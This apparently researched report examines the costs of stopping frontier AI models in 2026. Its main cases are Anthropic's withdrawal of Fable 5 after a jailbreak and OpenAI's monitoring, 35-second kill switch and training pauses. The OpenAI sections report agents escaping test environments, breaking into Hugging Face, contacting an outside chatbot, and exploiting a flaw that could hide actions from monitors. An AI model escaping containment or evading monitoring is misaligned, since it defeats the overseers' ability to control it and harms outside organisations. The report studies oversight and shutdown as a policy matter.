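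A control aimed at the jailbreak itself would have been more useful. Anthropic built one, an improved classifier, but it was not in place until the end of June. A cruder measure, such as sending every request that touched on software security to an older model, might have been ready on the first day. It is not known whether officials would have accepted this, though the source who spoke of fixing or pausing suggests that they wanted something short of worldwide withdrawal. Anthropic had no finer control to show the government that afternoon, so it had to withdraw the models from all customers, including Americans, who were never the target.

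### How long the stop took

Public records allow a rough reconstruction of the stop time. Eastern time was four hours behind UTC, so the directive arrived at 21:21 UTC.

| Event | Time (UTC) | Time after the directive |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic receives the directive | 12 June, 21:21 | – |
| Anthropic's status notice | 13 June, 00:50 | 3 h 29 min |
| Amazon's notice to Bedrock customers | 01:26 | 4 h 5 min |
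| Users have lost Fable 5, according to Axios | About 02:00 | About 4 h 40 min |
| Notion's notice | 03:04 | 5 h 43 min |
| Netlify reports failing requests | 08:25 | 11 h 4 min |

The status notice appears in Pulsetic's *We’ve suspended access to Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5* (2026). IsDown (2026), another outage tracker, gives the same time in UTC. Amazon's notice is in Pingoru's *Amazon Bedrock — N. Virginia* (2026).

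The time on a notice shows when it was posted, and the cut-off may have come earlier or later. Anthropic wrote in its notice that it had already suspended access, so the models may have stopped before 00:50. Amazon wrote only that Anthropic had asked it to revoke access, so some customers may have kept the models for longer. Netlify, a company that hosts websites and passes AI requests on to developers, reported that requests to Fable 5 were failing, but they may have been failing for hours by then. Its report, in Pingoru's *AI Gateway* (2026), is also marked as resolved on 15 June, more than two weeks before the model returned. The best estimate is that most users lost access between three and a half and five hours after the letter, and possibly sooner.

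Not all of that time was spent on technical work. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and other company officials spoke with the administration after learning that the controls were coming and argued that the jailbreak was minor, according to Axios. Switching off the models could have taken much less time than the full interval, which was itself short compared with the 12 to 14 days that the September 2025 routing fix took to reach every platform.

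Several outlets reported that Anthropic had 90 minutes' notice. Fortune (2026) attributed the figure to a source familiar with the company, who also said that nobody had previously told Anthropic of a national security threat. A company spokesperson confirmed to Politico that there was a deadline, according to NDTV's *Inside 24-Hour Talks That Led White House To Act*.

Anthropic's own posts do not mention the 90-minute deadline and begin their account at 5:21 p.m., the time of the letter. According to Axios, the government gave the deadline in a phone call at 1 p.m., so it expired at 2:30 p.m., almost three hours before the letter. Anthropic left the models running past the deadline, so the 90 minutes do not measure how fast the company can stop a model. The status notice came 7 hours and 50 minutes after the phone call.

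These times concern only customers' access, which is less than a full shutdown. The order did not stop Anthropic's American staff from using the models or require anyone to delete the weights or halt training. Anthropic also had an unusually small deployment to withdraw. At launch, Amazon's Bedrock service offered Fable 5 in only two regions, Northern Virginia and Stockholm, according to Yun (2026) on Amazon's news blog, although a separate Claude service on Amazon's cloud reached customers on four continents.

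### Resellers, running sessions and the switch to Opus 4.8

Anthropic could close its own API, but it needed its partners' help to cut off access elsewhere. IsDown's *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026) reproduces the message in which Amazon told its customers that Anthropic had asked it to revoke both models "for all users in all regions". Amazon had strong reasons to cooperate, since the order had the force of law and Amazon's researchers had found the jailbreak.

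Companies that offered Fable 5 in their own products also had to withdraw it. On 12 June, GitHub (2026) suspended Fable 5 in every version of its coding assistant, Copilot, and told users that the other Claude models were unaffected. Notion, which makes software for notes and shared documents, also disabled Fable 5.

People using the model at the time seem to have had no warning. Running sessions ended in errors, according to The State of AI, a news site, and paying businesses lost access at the same moment as free users. Anthropic's statement announced no grace period for work in progress. GitHub had advertised Fable 5 for long, autonomous coding tasks, where an abrupt stop loses the most work. Nobody appears to have published a count of the tasks that failed or the cost of redoing them.

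The effect on customers depended on how they accessed the model. In Anthropic's own apps, new sessions switched to the user's default model or to Claude Opus 4.8, the company's next most capable model, according to the directory Claude Marketplaces. Software that requested Fable 5 by name through the API got an error. Notion moved its Custom Agents, which users set up to do recurring work, to Opus 4.8, while Fable 5 became unavailable in its personal agent, according to Pingoru's *In compliance with Anthropic and US policy, we have disabled Fable 5* (2026).

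Anthropic was better prepared for the withdrawal than most developers would be, because it had launched Fable 5 with Opus 4.8 set up to answer any request that a classifier blocked. This happened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, according to Anthropic's launch post. API customers could also use a beta feature, described in Anthropic's documentation, to retry refused requests automatically on another model. But the API reports a refusal as a successful response, while a request to a suspended model returned an error, so software written to handle refusals would not necessarily have handled the suspension.

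The National Law Review article advised companies to search their systems for anything that still pointed to either model, including aliases, routing rules, fallback settings and test environments. Such a search takes staff time even at a firm whose product kept working. A firm that had set its software to always use the newest model might not have known it depended on Fable 5.

Errors on Opus 4.8 rose at 02:03 UTC that night, minutes after users had lost Fable 5 by Axios' timing. Pingoru's *Elevated errors on Claude Opus 4.8* (2026) shows that Anthropic closed the incident eight minutes later without naming a cause. The timing suggests that displaced users overloaded Opus 4.8, but the evidence from other incidents is less clear. IsDown lists six incidents naming Opus 4.8 in the two weeks before the suspension, none over the following weekend, and four on the Monday and Tuesday after that.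 In an incident on 17 June, paying users got "overloaded" errors for 1.7 hours, according to the automated summary in IsDown's *Elevated errors for Claude Opus 4.8* (2026).

Extra traffic could explain those later incidents. But many of the people who moved to Opus 4.8 had presumably been using it, or another Claude model, until 9 June, and the suspension also freed the chips that had been running Fable 5. The link is unproven, and if it exists, the effect on the first night was small.

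The switch was easy mainly because Fable 5 was so new. Customers' products had been running on other models three days earlier, and few firms could have rebuilt much around this one. After a year, they would have written prompts for it, given it tasks that older models cannot finish, and perhaps dropped their own backups. The order also did not cover older models. By Anthropic's account, Opus 4.8, the fallback, could find the same vulnerabilities that Fable 5 had found for Amazon's researchers. A government that objected to that ability in itself would have had to withdraw Opus 4.8 as well, and then most other companies' models.

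### The terms of the return

Restoring the models took far longer than stopping them. Senior technical staff from Anthropic travelled to Washington over the first weekend, and the company met officials almost every day in that period. After Lutnick's letter of 26 June, Anthropic still had to restore each approved organisation's access to Mythos 5. In the letter, Lutnick kept the controls on Fable 5 and reserved the right to change the list of approved organisations at any time.

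The Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic made Fable 5 available on its own services the next day. *Testing the Resumed "Claude Fable 5" on Amazon Bedrock* (2026), from the consultancy Classmethod, describes a test in which the model also worked on Bedrock on 1 July. Notion closed its notice at 22:08 UTC that day. The technical restoration therefore took about a day, while negotiation, new safeguards and testing took up nearly all of the 18-day gap.

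Fable 5 was more restrictive when it returned. The new classifier blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time, but it also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic tells the user when this happens and sends the request to Opus 4.8. The company has not said how many more requests are affected. Fable 5 already had a wider safety margin than any earlier Claude model, meaning Anthropic had deliberately set its classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless. Each false positive is a small inconvenience to the user, but the extra false positives will continue for as long as the new classifier stays in place.

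Anthropic also took on commitments to the government:

- designated agencies get earlier access to models that advance national security capabilities, and to their safeguards, with Anthropic's engineers working alongside the testers;
- Anthropic notifies officials of significant jailbreaks and shares its threat reports before publishing them;
- it provides dedicated research teams and a "significant compute allocation" for government testing.

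Separately, it began setting up round-the-clock monitoring of the channels where people report jailbreaks, and a programme for outside researchers to submit them. It and partners including Amazon, Microsoft and Google also started drafting a common scale for jailbreak severity. The scale would rate jailbreaks by how much they add to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack they help with, how easily someone could turn them into an attack, and how easy they are to find.

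These costs are ongoing, and Anthropic has given no figure for them. Not all of them result from the June order. The company had worked with the government on testing for nearly two years, and it says the commitments reflect that earlier work as well as new proposals. Some of the spending may pay for itself. If the severity scale had existed in June, the two sides could have argued about a score instead of about whether Anthropic was taking the problem seriously. The scale might reduce false alarms, although the government has not agreed to be bound by the result. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) called the settlement a fragile truce.

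### What the suspension cost

No published figure exists for what the suspension cost Anthropic. In its share prospectus, the company warns that similar actions could happen again. According to Reuters, it connects measures like the June order with harm to its reputation, while its warning about "material revenue losses" refers to its separate dispute with the Pentagon and other federal agencies.

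The direct loss of sales was probably modest. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5, a Mythos-class model*, subscribers were due to have Fable 5 at no extra charge until 22 June, so Anthropic lost no extra fees from them in the first ten days of the suspension. It had planned to charge them by usage after that date. API and cloud customers were paying from the start, but many could switch to Opus 4.8 and keep paying Anthropic. Anthropic lost the difference between the two bills, plus any spending that moved to rivals.

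Subscribers lost part of a 14-day introductory offer. They got four days before the suspension, and Anthropic gave them seven more in July, when they could use up to half of their weekly usage limits on Fable 5. The usage charges that were to follow the offer are not a cost of the order, because Anthropic had announced them at launch. The charges didn't last, since by 17 July Anthropic was treating a demand for usage credits on Fable 5 as a fault, according to Pulsetic (2026).

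Anthropic's later results do not settle the question. The suspension fell almost entirely in the second quarter, when the company made an operating profit. Revenue in the third quarter was 45% higher than in the second, which Mowshowitz considered slow for Anthropic. Among other things, he blamed stronger competition, disappointment with several Claude models, and Anthropic's rule that it keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days. Anthropic introduced the rule at launch so that it could detect and study jailbreaks, and it has acknowledged that the rule carries "real costs" with customers. GitHub left Fable 5 off by default for business customers, whose administrators had to accept the retention rule before switching it on. The rule is meant to make withdrawal unnecessary, but it may have lost Anthropic more business than the withdrawal did. Nobody has published the figures that would show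 whether it did.

Anthropic had filed confidentially for a stock market listing earlier in June, after a funding round that valued it at $965 billion, and Fortune (2026) suggested that the order might make a listing less attractive. After the controls ended, FutureSearch raised its pessimistic estimate of Anthropic's value over the following 90 days from about $627 billion towards $720 billion, while its median estimate stayed near $1.1 trillion. These are one forecaster's estimates, but they suggest that the order raised the chance of a very bad outcome for Anthropic more than it changed the most likely one.

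Customers' losses are even harder to find. GitHub apologised for the disruption, and Axios reported, without giving examples, that the loss of Mythos 5 had hurt allied countries' cyber defences. No company seems to have published a figure for lost work. Firms may have lost little work because they had used the model for only three days, or they may have seen no benefit in telling their own customers how much they relied on it.

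The withdrawal may also have cost other American suppliers business. Palantir, a US data analytics company, had no part in the dispute over Fable 5. But according to Tom's Hardware, France cited the withdrawal when it announced that it would replace the company with a domestic alternative. European governments were already moving away from American software, so the withdrawal was probably not the only reason.

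## OpenAI's monitoring and training pause in summer 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI models undergoing cybersecurity tests broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. On 7 August, OpenAI announced it could not rule out that Astra, an unreleased model, had "Critical" cyber capability, meaning the ability to find and exploit serious flaws in well-defended systems on its own.

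Anthropic's withdrawal of Fable 5 in June had cut off customers but had not affected training or most internal use. OpenAI, by contrast, kept its products running but had to be able to stop models inside its own research systems.

### From a flagged token to a pause

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, describes a process with four steps:

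1. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token it generates and pass on anything suspicious.
2. Automated investigators, which use more computing power, examine the model's tool use, whatever reasoning is available and the full sequence of events. They look for unauthorised access, data theft, destructive behaviour and attempts to defeat safeguards.
3. If the system finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the monitoring bringing the activity to light.
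4. Staff try to show that the alert is false. If they cannot do so conclusively within 30 minutes, OpenAI expects them to pause the work.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a process that allows at most 60 minutes from the first flag to the decision to pause, with up to 30 minutes before staff are paged and 30 after. Doubtful cases end in a pause, so the burden of proof is on whoever wants to continue.

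The hour doesn't include the time needed to carry out the pause or any time the model misbehaves before it is detected, which could be days. Both limits are targets, so a slow investigator or an unanswered page would add to the delay.

OpenAI had changed the early monitoring steps by the time it published *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) in October. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*, the largest training runs and the internal traffic of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, now skip the detectors and go straight to an AI reviewer. The reviewer runs after every turn and whenever an agent condenses its record of past steps to free up space. Because a turn can be long, OpenAI is moving towards checks at most 30 minutes apart. If the August targets still apply, the longest delay from misbehaviour to a decision would then be about 90 minutes,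 provided the reviewer detects the misbehaviour.

OpenAI tested its new monitoring system on a simulation of the July incident. The system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped, more than 30 hours before the actual break-in at Hugging Face, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments*. The result probably overstates how well the system would catch unfamiliar behaviour, because OpenAI had used its investigation of the incident to make its monitors better at spotting this kind.

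### The stop that failed on 20 September

A month after OpenAI described the process, a real incident tested it. A research model in a closed training environment found a way to contact an outside chatbot. DonanımHaber's *Durum ciddi*, a Turkish account of OpenAI's incident report, gives the times of the events.

| Event on 20 September | Time | Since outside contact |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The model gets a reply from the chatbot | 09:50 | – |
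| The monitor raises a highest-priority alert | 10:02 | 12 min |
| A person acknowledges the alert | 10:05 | 15 min |
| Staff stop the run by hand | 12:34 | 2 h 44 min |

Detection was well within its target. Under the 30-minute rule, staff should have dismissed the alert or paused the run by 10:32, but the run continued for another two hours. An automatic shutdown should have ended it sooner but failed, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). Diario TI's *OpenAI ya puede cortar en 35 segundos cualquier experimento con sus modelos* adds that there was confusion about whether the run should stop at all.

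About nine tenths of the stop time passed after a person saw the alert. Faster detectors would have saved a few minutes at most. A tested switch and a clear rule about who could use it would have saved more than two hours, and both require far fewer resources than reading everything a model produces.

OpenAI had similar problems before the new system existed. An internal team noticed agents reaching the internet in late May, but the people who handled a security incident in early July did not know how important this was. In a letter to OpenAI, Representative Greg Casar of Texas (Casar, 2026) wrote that the company's security systems had also flagged suspicious activity on 27 June and 5 July, and that evaluations continued both times. OpenAI fixed the software weaknesses it found in July before it restarted the tests, but it missed the wider problem.

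OpenAI later found earlier cases of outside contact that its monitoring system had rated less severely than it should have, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI*. The system sometimes treated an agent's failure to get the information it was seeking as a sign that the agent had not got out. In October, the evaluators METR and Redwood Research reported a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI told the evaluators it had patched every flaw affecting its production safeguards.

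### A central switch for research jobs

On 9 November, OpenAI announced a system for the last step, carrying out the stop. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central service that halts a research job's model output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene.

*Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) describes how Control Room stops a job. Each job gets an identification number from Control Room when it starts, and sends that number with every request to the inference engine, the software running the model. The engine checks the number's status before it responds. To stop the job, a person or a monitoring system has the number marked as terminated in Control Room, and the engines then refuse all further requests from that job. The 35-second delay occurs because the engines store recent statuses from Control Room instead of requesting a new one each time.

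OpenAI put the switch in the engines because researchers write and often change the code for individual jobs, while all the jobs use only a few kinds of engine. A badly written experiment can keep running after a stop, but it gets nothing more from the model.

With the switch in place, carrying out a stop takes about 1% of the hour that the August process allows for the decision. The switch covers only research systems. Raj reports that OpenAI already had ways to take down models serving customers, which run on more centralised infrastructure.

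OpenAI has not published what Control Room cost to build or run. One running cost comes from a safety feature that makes the engines deny every request when Control Room is down. As an illustration with invented figures, if research inference were worth $10 million a day and Control Room were down 0.1% of the time, or about nine hours a year, the outages would cost about $3.7 million a year even if no model ever misbehaved.

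### The 20% and what it pays for

The monitoring uses far more compute. In August, OpenAI estimated that it takes roughly 20% as much compute as the inference it monitors, though this varies a good deal between training and evaluation jobs. Reinforcement learning trains a model by trial and error, so the model generates a great many attempts, and the monitors have to check them.

OpenAI has not disclosed how much of its computing it monitors, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, so the 20% figure does not mean that safety takes a fifth of the company's computing power. A spokesperson said customers would not pay for the monitoring.

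OpenAI has expanded its monitoring requirement since then. In August, the requirement covered training and evaluations with tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, and all use of Astra with tools. By late October it also covered all internal Codex traffic, and by mid-November it covered most internal and external deployment, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). If the rate is still near 20%, the total cost is now considerably higher.

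How much of this counts as a cost of shutdown depends partly on the accounting, because a developer that never meant to stop a model would still want some of it. OpenAI already monitored many of its largest training runs and most internal use of coding agents before July. AINews reported that the earlier system for coding agents rated each interaction within 30 minutes of its end, and that the findings also helped OpenAI improve its models' behaviour. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) treats monitoring during training as one of the company's main ways of finding out whether a model behaves as intended.

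If OpenAI did not need to be able to shut down its models, it would not need to monitor them so completely or so quickly. Researchers studying bad behaviour can learn a lot from a sample of last week's records. Only someone who might have to intervene needs to check everything within minutes. A reasonable estimate of the monitoring cost due to shutdown is therefore the cost of complete, prompt monitoring minus the cost of slow, partial monitoring.

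In an invented example, OpenAI monitors $1 billion of inference a year at a cost of $200 million. If most of that monitoring would exist anyway and only a quarter of its cost counts towards shutdown, the standing cost is $50 million, as in the first break-even calculation, and the break-even chance of an emergency is 0.28% a year. If researchers could manage with a 10% sample, 90% of the cost counts towards shutdown. The standing cost is then $180 million and the break-even chance is about 0.8%, nearly three times as high. Someone who puts the yearly chance of a $50 billion catastrophe at 1% would pay for the monitoring in either case. The incidents of July and September show that models can get out, but neither caused damage close to $50 billion.

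Paperwork adds to the ongoing burden, because every research job that uses agents now needs an approved safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the work is safe enough to run. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that any frontier reinforcement learning run should need this kind of documentation to continue. OpenAI says its new requirements slow down releases.

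### What the pauses cost

OpenAI stopped different kinds of work for different lengths of time.

| Work stopped | Duration |
| --- | --- |
| Frontier inference in research clusters, for jobs that could run code or reach the internet | From just after the July incident; OpenAI let jobs resume one at a time |
| Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for deployment | Two weeks |
| The largest planned reinforcement learning run | Still on hold on 26 August |
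| Astra and cybersecurity jobs awaiting more isolated environments | A "significant number" still paused on 18 August |
| Training, evaluations and tool use for the most capable models | 11 days, to 1 October |

The two-week pause was the first time OpenAI had halted part of its development over safety, according to *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026). During the 11-day pause, which followed the failed stop of 20 September, OpenAI had teams of AI agents attack its research environments, and the agents escaped through previously unknown software flaws. OpenAI fixed the flaws and improved its shutdown systems before restarting, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The reports of the restart do not mention the largest planned run, so the hold on that run may have lasted much longer than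 either pause.

OpenAI cited "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gave no figure. The chips were probably not idle, because smaller training runs and evaluations continued. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported that the company moved resources to safety work, and OpenAI gave safety and alignment jobs priority in the move to the new environments.

The larger cost is likely to be delay. Suppose, with invented figures, that the paused chips cost $5 million a day and that other work recovers 80% of their value. A two-week pause then wastes $14 million. If the pause also delays a new model by two weeks, and that model would have earned $20 million a day more than its predecessor, the developer gives up $280 million in sales. It may recover some of this later if the model stays on the market two weeks longer, but not if a rival releases a comparable model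 first.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in August that new models would still ship soon and that the pause affected later ones. Later in the year, the company held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. Unlike Anthropic's customers in June, OpenAI's customers lost nothing they already had. They may have waited longer for a better model, which is a real loss but won't show up in customer complaints.

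OpenAI also gave up some of the training it had done. It will not resume training the model that contacted the chatbot in September, and it planned a new run with more work on the model's behaviour. After the July break-in, OpenAI quarantined the weights of the research model responsible for most of it.

The only outside estimate in dollars is for the computing used to investigate the July break-in. Experts told Fortune in early August that it had probably cost between $4 million and $15 million, as Forlini reported. The estimate excludes staff and outside advisers such as the security firm CrowdStrike. This was a cost of the break-in, not of being able to stop models, and an earlier stop would have left less to investigate.

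### More runs, more false alarms

Every extra run OpenAI monitors is another source of false alarms. Suppose, again with invented figures, that each run has a one in 1,000 chance per day of setting off a false highest-priority alert.

| Runs watched | False alerts per year | Chance of at least one on a given day |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 4 | 1% |
| 100 | 37 | 10% |
| 1,000 | 365 | 63% |
| 10,000 | 3,650 | Almost 100% |

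A false-alert rate that is barely noticeable with ten runs causes daily interruptions with a thousand. To keep the number of false alerts steady when the number of runs grows tenfold, the developer has to cut the rate per run to a tenth.

Real alerts would be much rarer than false ones. If a serious breach happens once in 100,000 days of running and the monitor catches nine out of ten, about one alert in 112 is real, regardless of the number of runs. With 1,000 runs, staff would see a false alert every day and a real one about every 16 weeks, so alert fatigue would be a serious risk.

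OpenAI's layers are a sensible answer to this. According to NDTV Profit, the company sets the first detectors to catch as much as possible and accepts some false alarms, because a later investigator can look up the purpose of a test and reconstruct what happened before anyone gets paged. It also reviews a random 5% of the activity that the detectors don't flag, to find out what they miss. The extra checking accounts for part of the 20%.

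The table is based on the optimistic assumption that false alarms on different runs are independent. Many runs use the same monitor and closely related models, so one bad update to the monitor could cause hundreds of false alarms at once. Staff could not clear them all in 30 minutes, and under OpenAI's rule they would have to pause every run whose alarm they had not cleared.

### Taking people out of the decision

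OpenAI wants to remove the half-hour of human review in the worst cases. It wrote in August that its end goal was "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues". It repeated this in a letter to House Democrats Casar and Doris Matsui while Congress was considering bills that followed the July incident. The Next Web's *OpenAI tells House Democrats it is building automated shutdown capability* (2026) dates the letter to 2 September, but Casar's reply of that day refers to a 31 August response.

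Having a person review alerts helps because someone who knows the experiment can see that an alarming action was part of the test. In the example of 1,000 runs, if each unnecessary stop costs $50,000 in lost work, stopping automatically on every alert would waste about $18 million a year. If staff can dismiss nine out of ten false alerts in time, the waste falls to about $2 million, plus their wages. Automation therefore costs roughly $16 million a year more than human review. With a 1% yearly chance of an emergency and $50 billion at stake, each percentage point added to the chance of stopping in time is worth $5 million a year. Automation is worth the extra cost if it raises that chance by more than about three percentage points.

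Saving 30 minutes would have made little difference in July, when the agents were active for days. A stop that did not depend on people recognising how serious the problem was would have helped in both July and September. The record so far therefore supports using automatic stops inside the laboratory, mainly because staff hesitated or misjudged the danger, and less because they are slow. But the automatic stop also failed in September, so OpenAI needs to test it regularly.

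A less disruptive arrangement is to pause the run automatically and let a person decide whether to resume it. Training runs normally save their progress at intervals, so a false alarm would waste a few hours of work. By November, OpenAI had moved partway towards this. Its monitor can trigger a stop by itself, depending on severity, according to Diario TI. Training jobs stop automatically if the monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 reported in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

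The trade-off is different for the paying customers whose agents OpenAI also monitors. Its *Misalignment monitoring* guide warns that the API offers no general way to resume a stopped conversation, so a false alarm can make the customer lose the whole task. Because the monitoring runs after the fact, a harmful action may already be complete, and stopping the conversation does not reverse it. Withdrawing an entire model by mistake would cost far more than stopping one task, $200 million in the earlier example, so half an hour of human review first is worthwhile unless the harm is spreading very fast.

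Outsiders cannot check where OpenAI has set this balance. The company has not published how often Control Room stops jobs or how many of those stops were mistakes, according to CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research*. It also declined to give Congress the logs of the July incident, which Casar called "deeply concerning". There are reasons to withhold the logs, since they would contain sensitive security details, but a yearly count of stops and false alarms would reveal little.

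### Anthropic's case for not pausing

A few days before OpenAI announced its pause, Anthropic argued that pausing its own most capable models was unnecessary as long as the safeguards described in a 186-page risk report held, according to The Next Web.

The reasoning is sound but incomplete. A pause sets a company back just as much whether or not there is a problem, and it achieves little if good safeguards have made an emergency very unlikely. OpenAI needed time to rebuild research systems that had just failed, but a company whose systems had not failed could reasonably keep training while it improved them.

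The weak point is the condition that the safeguards hold. In July, OpenAI's agents escaped from an isolated environment that the company had also tested and validated, through flaws nobody had known about. TechSpot reported that by late September Anthropic had admitted that its own agents had escaped a test environment and hacked three organisations. These escapes make OpenAI's confidence in its own safeguards look less well founded, though they don't prove that a pause in August would have prevented anything.

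Anthropic had once agreed to pause development if it discovered certain capabilities, but it softened that language in February 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026). A fixed promise sometimes makes a company pause when it doesn't need to, but a company that relies on its own judgment has to decide whether to pause when pausing would hurt it most.

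Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, called OpenAI's pause a positive sign but said that such pauses should last until a laboratory meets a safety standard, however long that takes. A company that does this alone risks falling behind its rivals. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026), OpenAI's head of global affairs called for mandatory monitoring and for shared standards on when development should slow or stop. Shared standards would reduce the risk of falling behind, because competitors would have to meet them too. But if each company could still decide whether its own safeguards were good enough, Anthropic could have made the same decision in August under the proposed rules.

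## Outages and Italy's 2023 ChatGPT ban

There are no customer figures for the work lost when Fable 5 was withdrawn, so the best measurements of lost work come from ordinary outages and from four weeks in 2023 when people in Italy could not use ChatGPT.

### Why an unplanned interruption works as an experiment

People who choose to use an AI model differ from people who don't, perhaps in skill or in the pressure they are under, so comparing the two groups mixes the model's effect with those differences. Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Code*, argue that a sudden loss of access avoids most of this problem, because everyone affected loses access at once for reasons unrelated to their work. Researchers can compare output before and after the loss, then subtract any change over the same period among similar people who kept access. If Italian output fell by 8% in a week when French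 output fell by 2%, the loss of access would account for about six percentage points.

An alternative to studying outages is to decide at random who may use AI, but this is getting harder because more people are opting out, which they cannot do in an outage. In an experiment that began in August 2025, METR paid 57 open-source programmers $50 an hour and randomly allowed or forbade AI for each task. METR (2026) reported that more programmers than before refused to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour, which probably put some people off. Between 30% and 50% of those surveyed held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI, and one participant finished none of the tasks for which AI was forbidden. The missing tasks are likely to be those where AI helps most, so METR thinks its results understate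 the benefit.

### Programmers in Italy

On 31 March 2023, Italy's data protection authority banned ChatGPT over privacy concerns, and OpenAI disabled access for users in Italy until 28 April.

Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, compared about 1,800 Italian users of GitHub, the code-hosting site, with about 6,400 in Austria and France. Italian programmers published roughly 50% fewer software releases in the first two business days of the ban, then recovered. This result applies only to users who listed an employer or other organisation, and only about 2.4% of them published a release on a normal day. Broader measures of their activity did not clearly change.

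Many Italians looked for ways round the block. Google's index of searches about virtual private networks (VPNs), which can hide a user's location, rose by 52 percentage points on the first working day. Use of hidden entry points to Tor, a network that conceals where traffic comes from, rose by about 9% over the week. Kreitmeir and Raschky suggested that programmers produced less because they spent time getting round the ban.

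Kreitmeir and Raschky later replaced this paper with *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), which reached a different result. They used data on more than 36,000 users, added Spain to the comparison and covered four workdays on each side of the ban. They found no overall fall in output, although Italians closed fewer issues (the bug reports and requests attached to a project). Less experienced users became about 10% more likely to produce something on a given day. ChatGPT's mistakes may have been slowing them down, since beginners find errors in code harder to spot, or it may simply have distracted them.

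Bonabi and colleagues followed 88,022 users in Italy, France and Portugal for 16 weeks, including the whole ban. They found that Italian output, measured by new projects, code changes and proposed changes, fell by 6.4% during the ban. Output from the newest quarter of users fell by 15.2% and had not fully recovered four weeks after access returned. More experienced users showed no clear change.

The two teams disagree about beginners. The length of the study does not explain this, because Bonabi and colleagues got similar results when they used only the first week of the ban. The teams defined inexperience differently and chose different comparison countries. Bonabi and colleagues also counted how much people produced, whereas Kreitmeir and Raschky mainly recorded whether people produced anything that day. Any of these differences could contribute to the disagreement. A cautious reading is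 that losing ChatGPT in 2023 reduced Italian programmers' public output by between zero and several per cent.

Both teams probably understate the effect of a full shutdown. People in Italy could get round the ban with a VPN because OpenAI's servers were still running, but a VPN would not help if the model were shut down everywhere. GitHub's Copilot, which ran on OpenAI's technology, also stayed available throughout the ban.

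The bigger problem is that programmers rely on AI far more now. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 GitHub developers and found that three generations of tools, from autocomplete to autonomous agents, raised the number of code changes by 40%, 140% and 180%. A programmer who returned to the old rate after a 180% rise would make 64% fewer changes, ten times the fall that Bonabi and colleagues measured. The loss of finished software would be smaller, because the tools increase shipped products much less than they increase code changes.

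The difference greatly affects C, the cost of one activation in the break-even test. A hypothetical firm with 1,000 programmers who each cost $800 a day would lose about $1 million over 20 working days if their output fell by 6.4%, and about $10 million if it fell by 64%. Using the Italian figures unadjusted in a 2026 estimate could therefore produce an error of a factor of ten.

### What stops during an outage

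More recently, Wu (2026), in *AIDA*, compiled a registry of 5,868 outages at 30 AI, cloud and software providers since January 2025, and matched it with activity on Ethereum, a public blockchain where people run automated trading programs. The blockchain records the release of each new program and its later trades.

After an eight-hour outage at Anthropic or OpenAI, the number of accounts releasing a new trading program changed as follows.

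| Day | Change from the normal rate |
| --- | --- |
| Day of the outage | −33% |
| One day later | −18% |
| Two days later | −34% |
| Three days later | +23% |

Wu's explanation is that an outage delays programs at different stages. Those in final testing miss their release that day, and those still being written miss it two days later. Some of the delayed work comes out the day after that. Over the four days, an outage lasting a third of a day reduced releases by about 0.6 of a normal day's total. An outage can therefore keep reducing releases well after service returns.

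These estimates are imprecise because accounts released only about four such programs a day. The average loss over the four days was 15%, but the plausible range is from almost nothing to 31%, and the rebound on the third day could be chance. The blockchain also doesn't record who uses which AI tool. Still, the same operators released other kinds of programs at about their usual rate, so a general disruption is an unlikely explanation.

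Programs that were already running kept trading. They don't call an AI model when they trade, because a model takes seconds to answer and the trades depend on milliseconds. Software that people had written with a model's help would also keep working after a full shutdown, at least until it needed repair, but a product that sends every customer's question to the model would fail immediately. An estimate of C has to separate these two kinds of use, and a developer's sales figures alone would not be enough for that.

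Users keep some of the benefit of an AI model when it is unavailable. Wu cites research by Brynjolfsson and colleagues in which customer-support staff who had worked with an AI assistant for several months kept their faster pace during its outages, presumably because they had learned from its suggestions. Such learning is less likely to help where the model does the whole task and the person only checks the result.

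*Does generative AI facilitate investor Trading?* (Cheng, Lin and Zhao, 2025) examined US stock trading during eight major ChatGPT outages between February and August 2023, which lasted about two hours on average, according to Chong's *Generative AI and the stock market*. It found that trading volume fell by about 10%, and by more for companies that had just published news. The fall began only about 30 minutes into an outage, so investors were probably using ChatGPT to digest information rather than to place orders.

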